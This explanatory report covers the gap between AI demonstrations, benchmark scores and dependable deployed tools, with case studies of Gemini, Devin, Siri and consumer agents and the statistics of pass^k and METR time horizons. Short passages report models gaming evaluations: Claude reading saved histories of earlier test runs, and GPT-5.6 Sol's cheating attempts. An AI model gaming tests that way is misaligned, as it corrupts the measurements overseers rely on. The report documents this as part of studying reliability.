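# The reliability gap between language model demonstrations and dependable deployed tools

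## What counts as a demo, a test score and a dependable tool

The reliability gap is the difference between what a language model tool can do in a demonstration and how often it works when people depend on it. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. Companies build these models into chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which scores on pre-release tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Its evidence runs to December 2025, when leading systems could pass licensing exams in law and medicine but still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. In *Towards a Science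 of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had improved rapidly but reliability had improved only slightly.

In a simple case, a customer tells an online shop that a water bottle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop replies through an agent, a language model that takes actions in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. To settle the request, the agent has to identify the customer, find the order, check the returns policy, send the right amount to the right card and tell the customer what happened. Software called a scaffold gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. A test of an agent covers the model and the scaffold together, as the AI developer Anthropic points out in its January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

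### One refund, three settings

In a demonstration, or demo, presenters show a tool performing tasks they chose. The firm selling the refund agent picks a simple order with one item and one payment card, and the audience watches a single run, meaning one complete attempt at the task. The audience can't tell whether the firm needed five runs to get a good one. The presenters also decide what counts as success, which may be only a message on the screen. Anthropic distinguishes such a message from the outcome, since an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The customer and the money are also usually invented, so nothing is at stake.

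A demo proves that success is possible, but some demos prove more than others. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demo "cooked up just to show you" impressed him least. He said one that the viewer can try was a bit better, but still well short of a product. When viewers type their own requests, the presenters no longer choose the task.

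A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an output succeeds. Anthropic describes an example benchmark task in which an agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. One program checks that the support ticket is closed and the refund has gone through. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. A second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly. The conversation may last no more than ten turns.

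A test score is much better evidence than the presenter's word, but the test's designers still choose the tasks, and they prefer tasks with a clear right answer. Tests often include few attempts. Rabanser and colleagues observe that agent benchmarks typically report one number from one run in an unchanging environment. That number is usually the success rate, or pass@1, which is the average chance that a single run succeeds.

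Graders make mistakes in both directions. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *τ-bench* that their customer-service benchmark, which checks the final database, can pass an agent that returned an item without asking the customer to confirm. Graders also reject correct answers. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991 and further digits. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic corrected the faults and used a less restrictive scaffold. A low benchmark score can therefore understate a tool's ability, and wrong answers on a benchmark don't harm anyone.

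Then the shop switches the agent on. It now handles production traffic, the requests that real users send to a released product. These can include two complaints in one message, an order that a relative placed, or a card that has since expired. The agent normally runs once for each customer. The customer may judge the result, the customer's bank may judge it weeks later in a dispute, or nobody may check it. If the shop receives 5,000 requests a day and gets wrong decisions on 2% of them, the agent will make 100 wrong decisions a day involving real money.

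A tail failure is one that is too rare to show up in ordinary testing but still occurs at the scale of real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare the hundreds or thousands of queries used in testing with the billions a day that widely used models receive. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 will probably not appear in 500 test tasks, but it will occur about a hundred times in a million requests.

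A success rate also does not show how serious each mistake is. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to correct. The other has permanently deleted shared documents.

### Reliability as engineers use the word

In engineering, reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US standards agency framework that is now under revision, uses a definition with the same elements, taken from an international technical specification. A claim that a tool is reliable has no definite content without a period and a set of conditions, and "The agent is 95% accurate" includes neither.

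Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, require a reliability claim to have a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the refund agent, the shop would have to decide whether a correct refund counts as a failure if the agent skipped the identity check (on Pan et al.'s account, it should). It would also have to list the languages, order types and payment systems that the claim covers. The evidence would have to come from the version in use, because a new model, policy document or tool can invalidate earlier results. Pan et al. class average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability rather than reliability.

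For a tool that answers requests, counting requests is often more useful than counting hours. Course notes from Central Connecticut State University, based on Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, describe the probability of failure on demand as the chance that a single request goes wrong. This measure suits services that people use only occasionally, while the rate of occurrence of failures suits systems that handle many similar requests in a short time. The shop's agent has a probability of failure on demand of 0.02 whether it serves ten customers a day or 5,000. At ten a day, the shop sees a failure about every five days. At 5,000 a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, it sees one about every 14 minutes.

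Three narrower properties help explain why a tool is or is not reliable. Consistency is how often repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. If the requests came from five customers, the airline would have treated identical cases differently and might face legal claims. Robustness is how well performance holds up when wording, data formats or tools change. An agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but has trouble with "end my plan" is not robust. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent reports 90% confidence but is right 55% of the time, a shop that approves every refund above 85% confidence will pay many refunds it should have denied.

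### Pass@k and pass^k

When testers run each task several times, they can summarise the results in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed. Both are averaged over tasks. The formula below for estimating pass@k comes from Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick one working program out of several attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where a success for one customer does not help the next.

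Suppose testers run a task n times and c of the runs succeed. The estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. Averaging over all tasks gives the benchmark's figure.

Both formulas count groups of runs. With n = 10 runs, c = 7 successes and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups. Only three runs failed, so just one group consists entirely of failures. The other 119 contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. The seven successes form C(7, 3) = 35 groups, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%, and a vendor could truthfully report either number for the same ten runs.

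| Successes in 10 runs | Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| 7 | 70% | 99.2% | 29.2% |
| 9 | 90% | 100% | 70.0% |

Counting groups of runs gives an unbiased estimate, because if the true success rate is p, every group of three independent runs has the same chance, p³, of containing only successes. Calculating directly from the observed success rate introduces bias. With an observed rate of 0.7, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% for pass@3 and 0.7³ = 34.3% for pass^3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that it consistently underestimates pass@k. It overestimates pass^k on average, because an observed rate that is too high raises the cube more than an equally large error downwards lowers it.

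*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the pass@k formula: each run must be an independent draw from the model, and n must be reasonably large relative to k. Ten runs is a small sample, and the 100% in the table's last row is for an agent that failed one of its ten runs. Runs are not independent if they affect each other through leftover files or an overloaded server. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier runs.

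Agents with the same average success rate can also differ in how consistently they perform on each task. A steady agent might always solve the same 60 of 100 tasks and fail the other 40, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task. Both have a success rate of 60%. The steady agent's pass^3 is also 60%, while the erratic agent's is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The order reverses on pass@3, where the steady agent scores 60% and the erratic agent 93.6%. Rabanser and colleagues consider the steady pattern far more manageable. A shop can learn which requests such an agent gets wrong and send them to staff.

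Of the two measures, pass^k is closer to engineering reliability because it requires success on every attempt. But the attempts all repeat the same task in the same test environment, so the conditions are much narrower than a shop's. A high pass^k is good evidence of consistency, though it doesn't show how the agent will handle an unfamiliar order.

### Assisting a person and acting unattended

A tool can assist a person who checks its output before it takes effect, or it can act without that check. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They say AI coding assistants have been widely adopted despite imperfect reliability because people review their output.

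Suppose an agent decides 1,000 refund requests and gets 90% of them right. If it acts alone, all 100 wrong decisions reach customers. If it only drafts decisions and a clerk catches nine in ten of the errors, only 10 do. The agent would need to be right 99% of the time to do as well without the clerk.

The clerk's time matters too. Suppose a refund takes ten minutes by hand and checking the agent's draft takes two. The clerk then spends two minutes on every request and another ten on the one in ten that needs redoing, an average of three minutes. If checking took nine minutes, the average would be ten, and the agent would save no time. A tool that is right 90% of the time is therefore most useful when errors are quick to spot, and it is nearly worthless if checking means doing the work again.

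People do not always check a tool's work well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, and a clerk who has just approved forty correct drafts is likely to check the next one less carefully. A tool with an approval button is not an assistant if nobody reads what they approve. Unattended agents can do harm before anyone has a chance to intervene. How easily a mistake can be undone also matters. A shop can correct an incorrect refund the next day, but it may never recover a deleted customer database.

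### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method measures all of this. Comparing public demos with the products that followed shows how long the products took to arrive and what the demos had that they lacked, though the well-known cases may not be typical. Probability theory shows how a known failure rate affects long tasks and heavy use, as far as its assumptions hold. Experiments that repeat the same task measure consistency, and experiments that change the wording, data formats or tools measure robustness. Both usually use benchmark tasks. Studies with expert reviewers and ordinary users test whether work that passed an automatic grader is useful to the people who need it.

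Measurements on production traffic show what users actually ask for, but Anthropic warns that there is often no known right answer to grade against. A post-mortem is an organisation's own account of what went wrong, why, and what it changed. It can identify causes that outsiders could not find, but organisations choose whether to write one. Surveys indicate how common deployment and abandonment are, as far as respondents know and will admit. Case reports from organisations show how a tool failed in an actual workplace, but they cannot supply a failure rate because, as Pan and colleagues stress, a count of incidents means little without the total number of tasks. Tests of safeguards measure how much a particular check or restriction reduces failures, and what it adds in time, expense or refused requests.

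## Public demonstrations compared with the products that followed

Between December 2023 and June 2024, Google, the start-up Cognition and Apple each demonstrated a language model tool that users could not yet rely on to do what the demonstration showed. The main cause differed in each case. Google edited successful responses together and left out much of the help its staff had given the model. Cognition showed its coding agent, Devin, doing a self-contained job, whereas users later tried it with their own code and tools. Apple filmed a version of its assistant Siri that worked, but not reliably enough to release.

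### Google's edited video

Google introduced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In it, a person draws a duck, plays rock-paper-scissors and shuffles a ball under cups, while Gemini appears to watch, listen and reply immediately. The video had 1.6 million views on YouTube when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Google disclosed in a line at the start of the video that it had shortened the sequences. The law firm Kelley Drye notes that Google also disclosed that it had reduced delays and shortened answers, in a description below the video that viewers had to click "more" to read.

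Google told Bloomberg that its staff had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed their questions. Gemini had not listened to a voice or watched any video. Google published many of the prompts in Chen's *How it's Made* (2023) the same day as the video. In the video, a hand silently makes a series of gestures and Gemini names the game. In Chen's version, Gemini received pictures of the three gestures together, with the question "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." When it received only the picture of a fist, it described a person knocking on a wooden door.

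Gemini needed more help with the cup trick. The staff explained the rules, gave it a notation for the ball's position, and worked through two swaps before asking it to continue. Chen says that Gemini didn't always get the shuffle right and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. The video shows no such mistakes. The trade magazine Assembly, drawing on Bloomberg's report, says the researchers edited together successful responses.

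The hints in Google's prompts would have made the demo unrepresentative even with no selection of takes. A person who holds up sketches of the Sun, Saturn and Earth and asks whether they are in order may not think to add "Consider the distance from the sun", as Google's prompt did. Users also had a weaker model, since Google's chatbot Bard ran on Gemini Pro and the more capable Gemini Ultra was not due until 2024. TechCrunch complained that the video did not identify which model it showed.

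Google defended the video. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, called it "completely real" and said all the prompts and responses were real, as Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said the video showed what products built with Gemini "could look like" and was meant to inspire developers. He also showed Gemini getting the planets right without the hint about the Sun, though his prompts told it that it was an expert on planets. TechCrunch, which called the video fake, accepted that Gemini had produced the responses but objected that the video misled viewers about Gemini's speed, its accuracy and how people interacted with it. Google unlisted the video in 2024 after an inquiry by a US advertising watchdog, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google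 Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024).

### Devin on other people's tasks

Cognition launched Devin on 12 March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described it as "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. One video showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork without human help. Cognition also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. That was about three times the previous best score, but Devin still failed on about six out of seven issues.

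At first only a small group could use Devin. In January 2025, Husain, Flath and Whitaker, developers at the AI company Answer.AI, published a detailed trial of it, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. They gave Devin 20 tasks, mostly from their own work. It succeeded on 3 and failed on 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive.

| Kind of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
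| Do research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin did well on its first task, moving data from a Notion database into Google Sheets in about an hour with only a few minutes of human attention. It often got stuck on later tasks. It spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support, and it invented features that did not exist. It also produced a colour theme for a web page that looked finished, but one of the developers tried to change the theme and found that it did nothing.

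All three successes came from the 11 tasks that did not involve existing code. If the successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, this would happen about one time in seven, so the split is weak evidence that Devin does better without existing code. Husain and colleagues found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and tasks that resembled the early successes failed. Delegating a task could therefore waste time. One developer spent several hours on Devin's attempts to add a feature, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

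Three successes in 20 is 15%, close to Cognition's own benchmark score. The tasks and graders differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But someone who relied on the benchmark score would have been less surprised by this result than someone who had only watched the video.

A second trial gave a similar result. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024), a developer at Liquid AI, spent $212 on ten tasks and got one full success, on the simplest task, and one partial success. Liquid AI kept its subscription anyway. Four months later, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, tuliren (2025) advised expecting Devin to complete 30–50% of the work and splitting large jobs into smaller ones. A developer who is ready to finish the job can use such a tool, but it is not the independent engineer presented at Devin's launch.

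Both trials are small, and the testers graded the results themselves. The trials also tested Devin as it was around the end of 2024, and coding agents have improved greatly since. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, cites Cognition's claim that business use of Devin grew by 50% a month for six months, which would be an elevenfold increase. The claim suggests that many companies now find Devin useful, but it doesn't include a success rate.

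Outsiders could check a demo from January 2026 more easily, because developers could download the code and try it. Michael Truell, the chief executive of the coding company Cursor, announced that a swarm of AI agents had built a web browser that "kind of works". According to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), the agents had run for a week without human help. A critical column, summarised in Briefly's *Cursor is better at marketing than coding*, said the code often failed to compile or run. But the programmer Simon Willison tried the browser and published screenshots, as he mentions in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), his interview with its engineer. The browser was a research project, so no product exists to compare it with, but Truell's description was fairly accurate.

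### Siri's error rate

In June 2024, at its annual developer conference, Apple showed a more personal Siri that would use information on a user's phone and take actions inside apps. By March 2025 the company had delayed it. Bloomberg then reported on a leaked internal meeting at which Robby Walker, the head of Siri, told staff that the technology worked properly only "two-thirds to 80% of the time" (quoted in Willison, 2025). At 80%, a person who makes five requests a day would see about one failure a day.

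Walker's range is unusually specific for an unreleased product, but it came second-hand, without a definition of failure or a list of the requests Apple had tested. Apple's public statements are broadly consistent with it. Craig Federighi, the head of software, said in June 2025 that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, said that shipping a product with an error rate Apple "felt was unacceptable" would have disappointed customers more than the delay (The Verge).

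Apple denied that it had faked the demo. In MacRumors' *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'* (2025), Federighi says, "We were filming real working software". 9to5Mac asked how many takes Apple had needed, which only Apple knows. The question is reasonable because a feature that works two-thirds of the time will usually give a good take within two or three attempts.

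Apple presented the rebuilt assistant, now called Siri AI, in June 2026, and Fortune (2026) described it as Apple's most significant AI push to date. Apple released it to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026), 27 months after the original demo. Reviewers who used test versions were mostly positive. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, was satisfied after a month, and Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, called it "a much better Siri". Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, was less enthusiastic and found it practical but plain. These individual impressions can't be compared directly with Walker's percentages, but they suggest that Apple's delay led to a product that people can use.

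### Advertised agents in the hands of new users

Presenters also know things about their tools that new users don't. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) compared the marketing of AI agents with what happened when people tried two of them. They first reviewed 102 products sold as agents. Of these, 98 were marketed for finding information, 44 for making recommendations, 36 for automating work, 31 for analysing data and 25 for writing, with many counted more than once. Companies used the word "agent" loosely, and the list includes recommendation features from Netflix and Spotify.

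The researchers then watched 31 people use Operator, from OpenAI, and Manus, a general-purpose agent. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before. Each attempted two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers had checked beforehand that the agents could do all three.

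Participants generally completed the tasks with reasonable success, and many were impressed. They rated the agents on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The highest average score (90.6, for Manus) and the lowest (69.8, for Operator) were both for making slides. But 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. Operator often could not get into online presentation software, possibly because the websites block automated visitors. It generally froze without an error message, and some participants did not realise anything had gone wrong or thought they were at fault. Shome and colleagues also saw Manus recommend courses that did not exist.

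The study groups the difficulties into five barriers:

- Participants did not know what the agents could do or how much detail to put in the first prompt.
- The agents asked for passwords, or made personal choices, before they had earned the user's trust.
- The agents didn't adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved, and participants wanted better ways to pause or correct them.
- Long activity logs buried the important steps.
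- The agents did not recognise when they were stuck or when their work was poor.

When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant took this as a request to make the slides and complained that Operator was "throwing the job back at me". A presenter at a demonstration can sign in before the audience arrives, avoid websites that block the agent and use a prompt that has worked before.

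The figure of 14 in 31 is the share of people who met an error during a session, not the failure rate per task. The sample was small and entirely American, and the trials covered only two products, one of which OpenAI has since merged into ChatGPT. But the researchers chose easy tasks, and they expect the same problems to be worse in less structured work with more at stake. The high ratings also suggest caution in using user satisfaction as evidence of reliability, because people may not notice that a tool has failed.

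### Demos that held up

These cases cannot show how often demos mislead, because journalists investigate launches that disappoint and few people go back to a demo that turned out to be accurate. A proper estimate would need a list of demos drawn up before anyone knew how the products would turn out. Live demos prevent presenters from choosing the best take afterwards. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI's new AI agent has a 'slow morning'* (2026) reported on 1 October that OpenAI's new Dots agents stumbled in a live demo. But a single run, good or bad, is a poor measure of reliability.

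Google's next demo of this kind held up much better. In May 2024 it showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant that could talk about whatever a camera was pointing at. In one scene, a person wearing smart glasses walked through an office and asked Gemini about what they saw, according to heise online's *Google Gemini Live*. Google began releasing live camera and screen sharing in its Gemini app in March 2025 and extended it in April to all app users with either of two recent phone models, according to *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing* (Sheth, 2025).

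Android Authority's *Hands-on* (2025) found the features "as awesome as promised". Beebom found that the app identified objects quite accurately, with minor problems, and SlashGear's *Google's Gemini Live Can Now See What You See* judged that the product deserved its wide release. These, too, are reviewers' impressions rather than measured success rates, and the release covered phones but not the glasses. But about 16 months after the edited Gemini video, ordinary users could point a camera at an object, ask about it aloud and get an answer in real time.

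## The arithmetic of long tasks, repeated use and rare failures

A presenter who films several takes of a demonstration needs only one to succeed. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that five takes all fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the presenter has an 83% chance of at least one success. With nine takes, that chance rises to 96%.

Editing matters more when a demo has several scenes. Suppose a video has six scenes, and the agent gets each one right 30% of the time. In a live performance, the agent would get all six right about once in 1,400 attempts (0.3⁶). A presenter who films every scene ten times and keeps the best takes has an 84% chance of getting a video with no mistakes.

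Viewers can learn little about an agent's reliability from a take selected from several. Suppose they want to know whether an agent succeeds 30% or 90% of the time. The better agent is three times as likely to succeed in a single live run, but only 1.2 times as likely to succeed at least once in five takes, because the weaker agent usually does too.

### Two agents that average 80%

Users depend on every run, so an agent's consistency matters as well as its average score. Suppose a steady agent and an erratic one both average 80% on a benchmark. The steady agent always solves the same tasks, so its pass^8, the share of tasks solved in all eight runs, is also 80%. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each run, so its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. With one run per task, both get the same score. Two runs per task are enough to separate them, since the steady agent solves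 80% of tasks both times and the erratic agent 64%.

The steady agent is usually easier to deploy, but only if staff can recognise the tasks it fails. If those tasks have nothing visible in common, this advantage mostly disappears. Both agents then give one customer in five a wrong answer, and asking the steady agent again produces the same wrong answer.

The erratic agent is the better choice when a program can check each result. With three attempts and a dependable check, it fails 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%, while retries don't help the steady agent.

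Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, describes OpenAI's GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all six runs 53% of the time, so GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it always passed if it attempted them more times.

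### Steps, hazard rates and half-lives

Most agent tasks consist of many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If all n steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
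|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

To complete 99% of 50-step tasks, the agent would have to get 99.98% of its steps right. Small reductions in the error rate greatly increase the length of task it can complete. The chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps if 1% of steps fail, and after about 138 if 0.5% do.

It is often unclear what counts as a step. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a human needs to complete it. He borrowed the hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that this rate is roughly constant for an agent, so that if it has not yet failed, it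 has about the same chance of failing in each further minute of human work.

Under this assumption, a 60-minute task is equivalent to six 10-minute tasks in a row. The chance of success must come out the same however one divides the work, so S(s + t) = S(s) × S(t), where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. Only an exponential curve has this property:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

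Turning the formula round gives the longest task that an agent can do at a required success rate p:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

An agent with a half-life of four hours, or 240 minutes, completes tasks of that length half the time. For an 80% success rate, its tasks can be no longer than 240 × 0.322, or about 77 minutes. The limit falls to about 3.5 minutes for a 99% success rate and about 21 seconds for 99.9%.

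### The half-life model against METR's measurements

METR's time horizons can be used to test this prediction. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and measures each task's length by how long the successful ones take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A four-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

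Ord used METR's data from early 2025, when the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With a constant hazard, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, which was within the margin of error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists newer figures from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The middle column below multiplies each 50% horizon by Ord's ratio of 0.322.

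| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon estimated by METR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min (21–105 min) |
| GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 5.9 h | 114 min | 66 min (32–132 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 12.0 h | 232 min | 70 min (27–170 min) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | 6.4 h | 124 min | 90 min (52–159 min) |
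| GPT-5.4, Mar 2026 | 5.7 h | 110 min | 54 min (24–109 min) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), Apr 2026 | 17.4 h | 5.6 h | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7 h) |

All six models have 80% horizons that are 27% to 70% shorter than the constant hazard predicts. For four of them, the prediction is still inside METR's interval, so the evidence from any one model is weak. The six results are also not independent tests, because the models attempted the same tasks and METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve. But the half-life model seems too optimistic about short tasks, which are the ones a business would most likely hand over without review.

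Horizon estimates for the strongest models are uncertain. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert. The estimates also depend on the method of analysis. In a March note, METR (2026) described a modeling correction that reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Cheating is a bigger problem. In a June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

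On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader set of tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful. A long horizon on tasks that a program can score is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will do work that requires judgement.

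### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula p^n assumes that every error is final, but agents can notice mistakes and correct them. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps and repairs nine in ten of those errors before they do damage. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. The constant-hazard model fit the data well, and Ord took this as a sign that agents in early 2025 were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

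People may be better than models at correcting earlier failures. The human testers in METR's early data succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be below 1%. Ord suggested better error correction as an explanation, but he also pointed out that the curve combines people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern. Hamilton (2026) compares the problem to cancer in large, long-lived mammals, which have far more cells that could turn cancerous than small mammals do and have probably evolved better ways to suppress errors. He argues that agents may need something similar for long tasks.

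Errors can also share a cause. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in 1% of tasks, gets every step of those tasks wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its average error rate per step is 1%, but it completes 99% of 50-step tasks, compared with 61% if its errors were independent. Multiplying step success rates therefore underestimates how often an agent completes tasks when its errors cluster in a few of them. But shared causes are bad for the operator of a large service, because one misunderstood policy can affect thousands of customers at once.

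Human time is also an imperfect measure of how much an agent has to do. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, running each task three times with each of two scaffolds. With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate fell from 76% on tasks that take people up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. The decline was much steeper in software than in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

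The decline was also much slower than a constant hazard per human minute would imply. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks and 80% of the longest, whereas a constant hazard that gives 93% at five minutes would give about 17% at two hours. Khanal and colleagues predict success on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes by raising the short-task success rate to the fourth power, and eight of the ten models did better than predicted. They nevertheless describe reliability as falling faster than the step formula predicts, and attribute this to agents persisting in their errors, citing Qwen3 30B and Mistral Nemo as examples.

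Their most informative result may be that the model GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its runs on short tasks, but 25% on the longest tasks, before completing the first part. Mistakes that build up over many steps can't explain these early failures, so at least some of the long tasks were probably harder from the start.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks in METR's data barely became more difficult for AI systems as the time humans needed rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

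### A hazard rate that changes

Ord withdrew his own hypothesis in February 2026. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Hamilton that uses the Weibull distribution, a standard model in which the hazard rate can rise or fall:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent succeeds more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and less often on shorter ones. The table shows the effect for an agent with a four-hour horizon.

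| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h | 4 h |
| 80% | 77 min | 36 min |
| 90% | 36 min | 10 min |
| 99% | 3.5 min | 12 s |

A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon that is 15% of the 50% horizon. METR's ratios for the six recent models run from 10% to 23%, so this curve fits them better than the half-life model, which implies 32%. At 99%, the estimated horizon depends more on the choice of curve than on the data. Ord reports that METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. He concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, the level much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

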